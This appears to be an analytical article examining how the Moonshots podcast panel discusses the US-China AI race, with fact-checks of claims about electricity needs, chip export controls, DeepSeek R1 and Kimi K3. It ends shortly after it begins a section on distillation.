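# The US-China AI race as discussed on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis

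## The podcast, its panel and its interest in China

*Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* is an American podcast about fast-moving technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Its host, Peter Diamandis, has a medical degree and founded XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions for inventors, and Singularity University, which teaches executives about new technology. The contest between the United States and China to build the most capable AI is a regular subject. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Elon Musk have both given their views on it as guests. The podcast has no connection with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

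The show began in October 2022 as *Moonshots & Mindsets*. PodM8, a podcast directory, dates the trailer to 4 October and the first five episodes, starting with an interview with Musk, to 5 October. Diamandis announced the launch in *Special Edition*, an issue of his newsletter, writing that he wanted to "inspire and guide entrepreneurs" who would take on humanity's large problems. He named Schmidt among the early guests and did not mention China.

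Audience figures for the podcast are incomplete, and some come from people with an interest in promoting it. Link Ventures, the venture capital firm of co-host Dave Blundin, advertises more than 10 million views but does not say over what period. One news episode from July 2026, *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment* (2026), drew about 321,000 views. Diamandis opens that episode by calling the show the number one podcast on AI, without naming the ranking. Rephonic, a podcast database, lists the show as twice weekly. The episode numbers are consistent with that, since episode 220 came out on 6 January 2026 and episode 272 on 19 July, 52 episodes in just under 28 weeks.

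### Interviews and panel episodes

In the interview episodes, Diamandis questions a guest at length, often with Blundin beside him. For the January 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), they flew to Tesla's factory in Austin and spent about three hours with Musk. The tone is friendly, and Diamandis sometimes makes the main argument himself. When discussing energy in that interview, he says that China is "running circles around us", and Musk agrees before talking about Chinese solar production.

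The news episodes bring together a panel that calls itself the "moonshot mates":

- Salim Ismail founded OpenExO, which advises companies on reorganising themselves around new technology, and is a partner in a venture fund.
- Dave Blundin founded Link Ventures, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and has known Diamandis since they were students.
- Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist and company founder, does much of the technical explaining.
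- Emad Mostaque, who often joins them, co-founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The hosts go through recent headlines with charts and social media posts on the screen. When a story seems too big to wait, they record what Diamandis calls an "emergency pod". The July 2026 episode was one of these. The panel met the day after Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model and talked for two hours, moving on to AI on smartphones, humanoid robots and data centres in orbit. The hosts also answer listeners' questions in separate episodes, one of which is listed as number 289 on Moon FM, another directory.

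The panel's speed makes it less accurate, though it does sometimes check itself. In *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment*, Diamandis cited Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, as proof that America trains brilliant people and then sends them home because they can't get a green card. Wissner-Gross had looked up the dates. Yang started his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, founded a company in China about a year later while still a student, and returned to it in 2019 despite offers from Google and Facebook. Diamandis thanked him and said "The point still stands". It may well hold for other graduates, but Yang is not an example of it.

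### Optimism as a purpose, and the panel's investments

Diamandis openly tries to influence his listeners' mood. In an April 2026 episode (StationLM, *SpaceX Goes Public, Claude’s Mythos Release, and the US Data Center Delay*, 2026), he said the podcast was meant to help people "stay positive about the future". He also announced a regular segment called "proof of abundance" to counter CNN, which he calls the Crisis News Network. Three months later he said the podcast's mission was to keep listeners informed and, "most importantly", optimistic.

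The show can be alarming about China at length, but Diamandis has committed himself to a hopeful ending before he knows what the news will be. The Kimi K3 episode begins by announcing that America has "just experienced an AI Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. An hour in, Diamandis encourages listeners to meet the news with hope and excitement rather than fear. Not everyone on the panel is as hopeful. The introduction to an interview Mostaque gave elsewhere, *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), gives his estimate of the chance that AI ends civilisation as 50%.

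Several of them also have a financial interest in the outcome. Diamandis and Blundin work together in Link-XPV, a fund run by Blundin's firm. According to KKCG, an investment group that put money into it, the fund backs AI start-ups at their earliest stages and expects to find about 75% of its deals around MIT and Harvard. The podcast and the fund help each other. Link Ventures lists the show's views on its website alongside its founders' university ties, and Blundin mentioned on air in April 2026 that 60 start-ups had pitched at his offices that day. Start-ups like these usually build on models trained by others, so a cheap and capable Chinese model lowers their costs, and a law that barred such models or slowed the release of new ones would hurt them. The panel's opinions on both questions match the fund's interests.

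Diamandis has an indirect stake in xAI, Musk's AI company and one of the American competitors. In that April episode he disclosed an investment in SpaceX "from the earliest days", and SpaceX had by then merged with xAI. SpaceX also hopes to put data centres in orbit, a business that looks better the more convinced people are that the United States cannot power enough of them on the ground.

Mostaque now runs Intelligent Internet, an open-source AI company, and his case for open models draws on his own career. He told the panel in July 2026 that Stable Diffusion had been downloaded between 100 and 200 million times while competing with models that were somewhat better but came with restrictions, and he expected a similar result for Kimi K3. He knows that history better than anyone else on the show, but he would also gain if open models succeeded that way again.

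### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability, though Schmidt reserves the word for intelligence beyond that of all humans combined. The panel has no agreed test for AGI, so it cannot say whether a race to reach it is already over. When Diamandis asked in *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment* whether AGI would take another breakthrough, Mostaque answered that it depended on the definition, and one panelist said AGI had arrived six years earlier.

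Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from huge numbers of specialised chips working together, and guests often measure it by the electricity the chips draw. Musk, for instance, put Cortex 2, a Tesla training cluster then under construction, at about half a gigawatt.

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it on private data and keep using it even if the maker or its government later wants to withdraw it. That hardware can be expensive. The panel estimated that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would need about two terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has.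 On the show, "open source" and "open weight" usually mean the same thing.

US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022, requiring a licence for chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its best processor with slower connections, and sold it in China until the department changed the thresholds in October 2023 to cover it. (Mostaque believes Moonshot AI was still using H800s in 2026.) In December 2024 the department added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need. A rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The administration had meanwhile stopped sales of the H20,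 a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It agreed in July to allow them again, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%, and in January 2026 the department began to consider applications for that chip case by case. The offer did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and in July 2026 the Moonshots panel still spoke of Chinese labs as having to manage without them.

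### Gilman Louie on leadership and values

The show took up the China theme early, before nearly all of those changes. In March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, Diamandis interviewed Gilman Louie in front of an audience at Abundance360, his private summit. He released the conversation on 13 July as episode 54 of Moonshots, *The Coming Global AI Conflict w/ Gilman Louie* (2023). Louie had run In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. He had also served with Schmidt on a federal commission on AI, and he credited its 750-page report with prompting more than $250 billion of government spending. He was not neutral on whether America should spend more, since by the time of the interview he was setting up America's Frontier Fund, a $500 million fund for technologies he considered vital to the country.

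In *moonshots ep54 gilman louie global ai conflict transcript*, Louie told Diamandis (2023) that China was the first country to declare AI critical to the nation, and that it wanted to be "in a leadership position as the global AI leader" by 2030. China's cabinet, the State Council, did set that target in a development plan of July 2017. Louie traced the Chinese effort to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and called that China's Sputnik moment. Three years after that episode, Diamandis also used the word "Sputnik", this time for a Chinese model that alarmed Americans.

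He also argued that the contest between the two countries was partly about missiles and partly about whether the world's information systems would be "fundamentally Chinese, fundamentally American, fundamentally European". Developers choose the data a model learns from, he said, so they inevitably build their own biases into it. He did not think better engineering would remove these biases, because by bias he meant the shortcut any mind uses to reach a judgement. When other countries and companies build applications on the model, they take on its assumptions along with its abilities.

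Louie limited this claim to "this current generation of generative AI", and he gave no example of a model whose values had changed what its users did. Open weights also complicate his argument, because a buyer who can retrain a model can change at least some of its built-in assumptions. In the July 2026 episode, a panelist raised nearly the same worry, describing the "soft power" China would gain from placing "a Chinese educated brain" in critical systems around the world.

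Louie was less consistent about whether this amounted to a race. Diamandis suggested at the outset that whichever country dominated AI over the next five years would go on dominating it, and he pressed Louie on who would win. Louie began by saying that both governments saw a winner-takes-all competition. But he later called winning and losing the wrong framework, since "winning defines a finite game" and this one had no end, and he preferred to speak of leadership. By the close he was saying that America did want to win, but not in the winner-takes-all sense. The distinction made little practical difference, because he advised speeding up either way.

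Louie gave two reasons for moving faster. The first was that the world might build on Chinese AI if Western companies were slow, and he thought Chinese companies were already quicker to put the technology to use. The second was safety. Someone had phoned him to propose a moratorium, arguing that AI behaved like a nine-year-old who could help build weapons. Louie replied that the code was already public, and that one trains an unruly child to be smarter and gives her some rules. He thought the dangerous period was between nine and thirty, so "we got to move faster not slower". His argument assumes that a more capable system will also be better behaved, as most people are by thirty, but he gave no evidence that AI develops that way.

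He did want some rules, including a ban on using AI to design toxins, and he urged American companies to regulate themselves before governments did. He also criticised them for imposing American ethics on Europe. That criticism is in tension with the hope that American values would prevail, but it showed more care about other countries than much of what followed on the show.

### The main China episodes

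Besides the Schmidt and Musk interviews, the show's main episodes on China include discussions of a pause in AI development and an appearance by Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who favours US-China cooperation. Moonshots numbers its episodes in order of release, so dates marked "about" in the list are estimated from the episodes before and after.

- Episode 54, 13 July 2023: Gilman Louie on AI leadership and values.
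- Episode 146, about the end of January 2025: the Chinese lab DeepSeek.
- Episode 183, July 2025: Eric Schmidt on superintelligence.
- Episode 207, about November 2025.
- Episode 214, about December 2025.
- Episode 220, 6 January 2026: Elon Musk on AI, energy and abundance.
- Episode 225, about late January 2026.
- Episode 241, second half of March 2026.
- Episode 263, about June 2026.
- Episode 272, 19 July 2026: the emergency episode on Kimi K3.
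- Episode 281, about August 2026.

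## The case that America must win and that electricity will decide it

Louie was unsure whether to call the contest a race, but Eric Schmidt has no doubt that it is one. "I want to win the AI race," he told Diamandis in episode 241, recorded at the Abundance Summit in March 2026, and he wanted the country to do "whatever it takes". He was equally firm, in the transcript by The Singju Post (2026), that China is a competitor and not an enemy. He said China has plenty of money, very smart people and a work ethic at least equal to America's. By winning, he hopes to protect freedom of speech and of association, values he wants the system that America builds to reflect.

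He did not say what would count as winning. He said the two countries are heading in different directions, with American companies aiming at AGI and superintelligence while Chinese ones put AI into the products around their customers. If so, each country could win the contest it cares about most.

By "whatever it takes", Schmidt means fairly ordinary measures such as quicker energy permits, a better grid and more skilled immigrants. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported, he had co-written a paper that opposed a government-backed push for AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that such a push could backfire. The two views are compatible if private companies do the racing and the government removes obstacles for them, but Beijing may not find a private race towards superintelligence any more reassuring.

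Schmidt has a professional stake in the theme. He co-founded and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit. Goldman (2025) reported that its Washington expo offered panels on winning the "AI innovation race". In a discussion at Brookings, Ryan Hass observed that Trump administration officials also often use the theme to explain their drive to produce more energy and regulate AI companies less.

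### Electric cars and cheap robots

Schmidt thinks America carelessly let China dominate electric vehicles, and that Americans don't notice the mistake because their government keeps Chinese cars out. He fears the same will happen with robots. He describes a robot as a brain plus actuators, the motors that move its joints, and electric car suppliers already make similar motors in huge numbers.

He limited the prediction to cheap robots, which he called "fun toys" for now, and excluded expensive and industrial machines. Shipment figures support the prediction. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped more than 9,000 of them, while Tesla and Figure, the best-known American makers, shipped about 150 each. His exception for industrial robots may have been too generous to America. The International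 Federation of Robotics found that Chinese factories installed 295,000 of them in 2024, against 34,000 in the United States, and that Chinese suppliers made more than half of those installed in China.

None of this shows who will build the most capable AI, which Schmidt seems to treat as a separate contest. He expects America to reach AGI first, thanks to chip controls, and China to dominate robots and clean-energy hardware, according to RDCO's *Moonshots EP 207* (2025), a machine-made summary of his November 2025 appearance.

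### The 92-gigawatt shortfall

Electricity matters to Schmidt because he expects AI to use it to do the work of researchers. He asked his audience to imagine a company with a thousand excellent scientists working on AI that one day switches on an AI able to do their job. The company could run perhaps a million copies, limited only by power, since the copies would need no housing or salaries. He called this the San Francisco consensus and said its believers expect it within two or three years. He also said it was not happening yet and that scientists disagreed about how to get there.

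On Moonshots (2025) the previous July, he had called electricity AI's "natural limit" and said America would need 92 more gigawatts. By March 2026 he was calling the same number a shortage "between now and 2030". That is a stronger claim, because America would be short the full 92 gigawatts only if nobody built anything. American developers added about 49 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration, though most of it was solar panels and batteries, which cannot run around the clock.

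Schmidt converts the 92-gigawatt shortfall into nuclear plants. At 1.5 gigawatts each, it comes to about 61 plants, and he said that America was building "zero or one". In the July version, he counted one gigawatt per plant, which makes 92 plants. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) also reported that version. One gigawatt is closer to the capacity of a typical American reactor. The country's 94 working reactors have a combined capacity of about 97 gigawatts, so Schmidt is asking for roughly a second nuclear fleet, or its equivalent in gas and solar.

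The number is hard to trace. Schmidt credits his own testimony to Congress, but in April 2025 he gave the House Energy and Commerce Committee two figures, 29 more gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, which add up to 96. In a TED talk, he said 90, according to Video Highlight's *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped*. The figures in the testimony match a forecast Goldman Sachs published in February 2025, in which data centres grow from 55 gigawatts to 84 in 2027 and 122 in 2030. That forecast covered the whole world, and both increases start from the same 55 gigawatts, so adding them counts the first 29 twice. If Schmidt's number comes from this forecast, it is much too high for the United States. The link is a guess, because he has credited only the testimony.

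Forecasts for the United States alone, mostly from 2025, tend to be lower:

- The Department of Energy assumed 50 gigawatts of new data-centre demand by 2030, from a range of 35 to 108.
- The International Energy Agency expected American data centres to use about 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024. Spread evenly over the year, that is 27 gigawatts.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in December 2024, put total demand in 2028 at 74 to 132 gigawatts, including the data centres that already existed.

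So 92 gigawatts is near the top of the range, but not absurd. It is hard to reconcile with another estimate Schmidt gave on the same stage, that data centres will use 10% of American electricity. The country uses about 500 gigawatts on average, so 10% would be about 50, including today's data centres. The two estimates could be consistent if the 92 gigawatts are peak capacity and the data centres draw much less most of the time.

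The distinction between peak and average matters for the remedy as well. A grid has to cover the hottest afternoon of the year and has power to spare in most other hours. Norris and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, calculated that existing American power systems could take on 98 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back at peak times, losing only 0.5% of their annual consumption. They did not model local bottlenecks in transmission, which can be severe. Musk made a similar point in episode 220, when he told Diamandis that batteries charged at night could double the energy America gets from its existing plants. (Tesla sells such batteries, and doubling is an upper limit, because wind and solar farms can't run at full output all day.)

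### Five trillion dollars

Schmidt puts the cost of a gigawatt of data centre at about $50 billion, including the hardware and software. A hundred gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, which he is confident American investors could raise over five years. That is $1 trillion a year, or a little over 3% of American GDP. He regards American investors' willingness to fund dreams "on a wing and a prayer" as an advantage that neither China nor Europe has.

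He had been more cautious in July 2025. He said that a $50 billion data centre loses its value in three or four years, so its owner needs $10 billion to $15 billion a year just to cover the infrastructure, and that in most places the revenue was "not there yet". For 100 gigawatts, the cost would be $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. I would expect a discussion of America's limits to cover that cost at least as fully as the nuclear plants, but the panel did not return to it.

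Electricity is a small part of this expense. A gigawatt of power for a full year costs about $600 million at $70 per megawatt-hour, a fairly typical industrial price. That is roughly 5% of Schmidt's annual infrastructure bill. A company that has the chips can afford to pay several times the normal price for power, but it may be unable to buy a quick connection to the grid.

High-voltage lines run past Musk's own data centre in Memphis, but connecting to them takes a year, he said in episode 220, transcribed by The Singju Post. So xAI assembled a gigawatt from gas turbines of 10 to 50 megawatts each, with batteries to smooth swings in demand. Musk predicted that by the third quarter of 2026 chips would be arriving faster than companies could switch them on. Blundin didn't believe it. With chips that valuable, he said, "I would find a way to turn them on", if necessary by spreading them around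 the world to answer users' queries. The Memphis data centre seems to support Blundin, since xAI found a way to power it without waiting for a grid connection.

### The efficiency objection

Schmidt thinks engineers will make computing more efficient if electricity is scarce, but he expects total consumption to rise anyway. In July 2025 he quoted an old industry joke about Andy Grove of Intel and Bill Gates of Microsoft: Grove giveth and Gates taketh away. Intel would produce a faster chip, and programmers would immediately use up the gain. When Schmidt repeated the argument in March, Diamandis identified it as the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

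The paradox depends on how strongly demand responds to lower costs. If a new chip cuts the energy per calculation by a factor of *k*, and the lower cost raises the number of calculations by a factor of *k*^*e*, total energy use changes by a factor of *k*^(*e* − 1), so it rises only if *e* is greater than 1. When energy per answer halves, total consumption doubles if people ask for four times as many answers, but falls by a quarter if they ask for only 50% more.

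*Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the world's data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 while using only 6% more energy. As AI took off, American data centres' electricity use rose from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates. Schmidt is probably right about the present boom, but the earlier decade shows that his rule does not always hold. The rule also doesn't tell us whether America or China will turn electricity into better AI, because it implies only that both will want more of it.

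### Musk's figures for China

Musk said in episode 220 that China's factories can produce about 1,500 gigawatts of solar panels a year, that the country's electricity output would pass three times America's in 2026, and that on current trends China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute". Diamandis added that China had "put in" 500 terawatt-hours in the last year, 70% of it solar.

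The solar claim is about factory capacity and is somewhat high. Most estimates put China's capacity for making panels at a little over 1,000 gigawatts a year. The factories run well below capacity and export much of what they make. China installed 315 gigawatts of solar in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. Because of nights and clouds, those panels produce about as much energy in a year as 40 gigawatts of power plants running constantly. That is still close to half of Schmidt's whole shortfall, added in a single year.

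Diamandis's numbers are more accurate than his wording. Terawatt-hours measure energy, which a country generates rather than installs. But Chinese electricity use did grow by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the new panels would generate roughly three quarters of that in a year.

Musk's second claim is wrong. China generates a little under two and a half times as much electricity as America. To reach three times in 2026, its output would have had to grow by more than a quarter in one year, but it has recently grown by about 5% a year. He may have been thinking of installed capacity, where the ratio is about three to one.

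His claim about compute matters most here, and the evidence is against it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. The study covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines, but China would need a very large number of hidden ones to reverse a five-to-one ratio.

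| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Installed generating capacity, end of 2025 | about 1,300 GW | about 3,900 GW |
| Electricity, 2025 | about 4,400 TWh | about 10,400 TWh |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 (International Energy Agency) | about 180 TWh | about 100 TWh |
| Share of known AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | about 75% | about 15% |

### Power without chips

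China has had far more electricity than America for years, yet it has much less AI compute. Schmidt said that the limit is electricity, but he partly conceded that chips matter too when he said of China that "if they get the chips, it's going to be one heck of a race". Electricity may be what holds America back, but China is short of chips. Jordan Schneider, an analyst of Chinese technology, puts China's disadvantage in chip production at 10 to 12 times, according to StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* (2026), another machine-made summary.

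Cheap power helps China make do with worse chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's own processors, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's machine could do nearly twice as much computation as Nvidia's while drawing about four times the power. China has the electricity to spare, but it is short of chips, and each Huawei machine needs more than five times as many as Nvidia's.

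Musk answered that China will "figure out the chips" because each new generation of chip-making brings a smaller gain. He said that moving from 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre production yields only about 10%. Blundin added that AI, unlike older software, can use a very large number of mediocre chips, so China could do with 7-nanometre chips what it did with solar panels. The 10% is roughly right for speed. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, advertises a 25% to 30% cut in power for the same step, and Musk says power is what's scarce. Neither Musk nor Blundin explained how China would make so many chips without the best manufacturing equipment, which export controls keep it from getting.

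The argument would be much stronger if China could make enough chips. It could then switch on new chips as fast as it made them, while American companies waited for grid connections. Until then, China can't fully use its spare electricity. America can also draw on other countries' power. Schmidt expects some of the supply to come from Canada and the Arab world, and he generally supports building data centres in the Gulf.

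### Data centres in orbit

Another proposed answer is to put data centres in space. When Schmidt explained why he favours this, he said, "I'm part owner of a rocket company." Earlier in the conversation, he mentioned that he had started a data-centre company with friends. Musk has an even larger stake through SpaceX.

Musk sees a path to launching 100 gigawatts of solar-powered AI satellites a year. His figures are consistent. A million tons of satellites at 100 kilowatts per ton makes 100 gigawatts, and carrying them at 100 tons per flight would take 10,000 flights a year, slightly more than one an hour. He expects each flight to carry 10 megawatts of computing at a marginal cost of about $1 million, so launching a gigawatt would cost about $100 million, a small fraction of Schmidt's $50 billion. The plan depends on reusing all of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, quickly and many times.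 When Musk spoke, SpaceX had reflown only the booster. Blundin asked for a rough timeline, and Musk replied that 10,000 flights was a small number by the standards of aircraft.

Cooling is harder in space than on the ground because there is no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A surface at 27°C gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side. At that temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of two-sided radiator, even before allowing for the sunlight it absorbs, though hotter radiators could be smaller. It would also need several square kilometres of solar panels. Blundin thinks engineers have "largely figured out" the cooling, and Schmidt says that the technology is understood and that the choice between orbit and the ground is a business question. Satellites would replace only the power station, so they would suit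 a country with plenty of chips and too few grid connections, which describes the United States far better than China.

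## The case that chip controls backfired and Chinese open models help everyone

China is short of AI chips largely because the United States restricts their sale. The Moonshots panel thinks this shortage made Chinese AI better. Mostaque was already making a version of this argument in episode 146, recorded in late January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 was an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering, and it reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips.

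### What made DeepSeek R1 cheap

According to *Moonshots EP 146* (Diamandis, 2025), a machine-made summary, Mostaque gave three main reasons for the low cost. One was mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into many small networks and uses a router to send each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

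Another was low-level code. DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of their software in PTX, a language close to the chip's own instructions. To make up for the slow connections between their H800s, they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. The controls clearly encouraged this kind of ingenuity, but much of it only recovered performance the controls had taken away, so a lab with unrestricted chips would have needed it less.

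The third was reinforcement learning. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. This raised the score of R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek's model, from about 16% to over 70% on a hard American mathematics competition. Mostaque compared it to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning for its own reasoning model, although no chip shortage had forced it to.

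In the summary, Mostaque also accepts a training cost of $1.2 million, which matches neither of DeepSeek's papers. The V3 paper gives 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers V3's final training but not earlier research and experiments. The R1 paper, in the version *Nature* published in September 2025, gives $294,000 for turning V3 into R1. Together, the two costs come to about $5.9 million, nearly five times the figure in the summary.

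Neither paper includes the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on them and had access to around 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Not all of that spending should be attributed to R1, since DeepSeek also uses the chips to run other experiments and answer users' questions. Still, a newcomer with $6 million could not have done what DeepSeek did. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

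### Kimi K3

Eighteen months later, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and the panel recorded episode 272. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen had already called R1 an "AI Sputnik moment". Diamandis used the same label for K3, and one panelist thought it was an understatement.

The panel's favourite evidence was a chart by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that plots each model's score against its cost per task. K3 had the third-highest score, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but no other model was both better and cheaper.

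Diamandis went further and said that Chinese labs had "jumped the fence". K3 did take first place in a ranking of models that write the visible parts of websites. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, concedes that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and has a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with both. On the 35 tests that Moonshot AI published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

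Wissner-Gross also said that Moonshot AI claimed to have had the best open-weight model for nine of the past twelve months, but the company had claimed to have the largest.

### Whether the controls backfired

Diamandis asked whether the chip embargo had simply pushed China to develop its own technology. Wissner-Gross replied, "Of course that's what happened." He argued that large efficiency gains had always been available, and that Chinese labs went looking for them sooner because they couldn't buy the best chips. Blundin compared the policy to sending a few troops to Vietnam and then a few more. He called it "enough to irritate but not enough to actually work", and said the techniques it inspired would never go away.

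One of these techniques is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At the usual 16 bits, K3's weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot AI trained the model to work with most weights stored at about 4 bits, so the download is 1.56 terabytes.

Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, agrees with part of this account. Fortune (2026) reported that Zhang said in Davos the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency. That is good evidence that scarcity influenced what the company worked on, but not that it would have built a worse model with more chips. Chinese labs compete with each other on price, so they would have wanted efficiency anyway.

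Efficiency also multiplies the value of chips. If American labs have five times as much compute but Chinese labs get 2.5 times as much out of each chip, the American advantage shrinks from fivefold to twofold. If the Chinese labs then publish their methods and the Americans adopt them, the advantage returns to fivefold. Moonshot AI publishes a good deal, so its discoveries help its better-equipped rivals too.

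Mostaque made nearly the same point in the episode. He said American hosting companies such as Fireworks could run K3 ten times more cheaply than Chinese ones because they can buy Nvidia's and AMD's newest chips. If he is right, the controls still put Moonshot AI at a large disadvantage when running its own model.

Moonshot AI ran short of computing capacity almost immediately. On 19 July, the day the episode came out, it stopped selling new subscriptions because it couldn't keep up with demand (Caixin, *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups*, 2026). TechNode (2026) reported that the pause applied only to new consumer subscriptions and that existing subscribers kept their service. The shortage by itself is weak evidence of the controls' effect, since American labs run out of capacity too, and Mostaque listed compute first among their constraints. But American companies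 can order Blackwell chips when they run short.

Releasing a model's weights is one way around the chip shortage, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* also makes this point. Moonshot AI gains users and influence by releasing its weights, though it may earn less from those users.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, he expected the company's total output of computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. He concluded that Washington should keep the controls because selling China better chips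 would give away a growing advantage.

McGuire's forecast depends on Huawei's published plans and could turn out wrong. But McGuire is right to respond to the panel by focusing on how much AI China can build and run in total, because one excellent model isn't enough to determine that.

Blundin's complaint that the embargo was too weak to work could also support a stronger one. Moonshot AI's launch announcement mentions tests on Nvidia's H20, one of the weaker chips that Washington has at times allowed into China. K3 therefore shows what a good lab can do under controls that let some chips through.

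The backfire argument is more convincing about hardware over the long run. The controls give Huawei customers who would otherwise prefer Nvidia, and Mostaque said Moonshot AI had designed K3 to suit Huawei's and Alibaba's next chips. But Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry in 2014, so the controls have at most sped up an existing policy. If Huawei does catch up, the panel will have been right about the embargo, but K3 can't yet show that the controls are having this effect.

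### "1% of the cost"

One panelist cited the Keller Jordan speedrun, a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as fast as possible. He said the contestants had cut the original cost by 99%. He also said K3 was proof that the same reduction was possible for frontier models, so that when Musk spends billions on a model, "there is a 1% cost version" of it.

The first part is plausible. The contest began from a run of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia chips, and in 2025 the record fell below three minutes, a cut of more than 93% on the same hardware. But the small GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and K3 has more than 20,000 times as many. Contestants only have to reach a fixed score at predicting ordinary web text, whereas a frontier lab also has to teach its model to write software and work for hours without supervision. Musk's engineers have also had years to adopt the same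 improvements, so a method that saves 99% over an old training recipe would not save 99% over whatever they use now.

At least one idea from the contest, an optimizer called Muon, did work at a much larger scale. Jordan developed Muon, which is a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, and Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it roughly halved the computation needed for a given result. K3 uses a version of it. American labs can use it too, and OpenAI hired Jordan.

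For K3 as a whole, Moonshot AI claims about 2.5 times the efficiency of its previous generation, K2. Five successive improvements of that size would give a factor of about 100. The company's launch announcement gave no training cost, so the panel had no K3 figure from which to calculate 1%. Mostaque estimated on air that K3 had taken about as much compute as Inkling, a new open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. The episode put K3's active weights at 50 billion, less than half the true number. If he used that figure, he underestimated K3's compute by about half.

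Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Anthropic charged the same in 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its mid-range model, so K3 does not sell at 1% of the American price.

Blundin made a more modest claim in the same episode that is easier to believe. He said that just knowing a formula works could cut a follower's research costs by 90% or 95%, because the follower can skip the dead ends, though he offered no data for the percentages. If he is roughly right, K3 shows that following is cheap, but somebody still has to pay for the original research. The panel compared this to medicines, where Americans pay for the research and other countries buy generics. Generic manufacturers need new drugs to copy. Mostaque guessed that the leading American labs had lost three quarters of their value in three months, which, if it lasted, would make it harder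 for them to fund the research that others follow.

### Distillation

American labs point to distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs, as another explanation for China's progress. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot AI.

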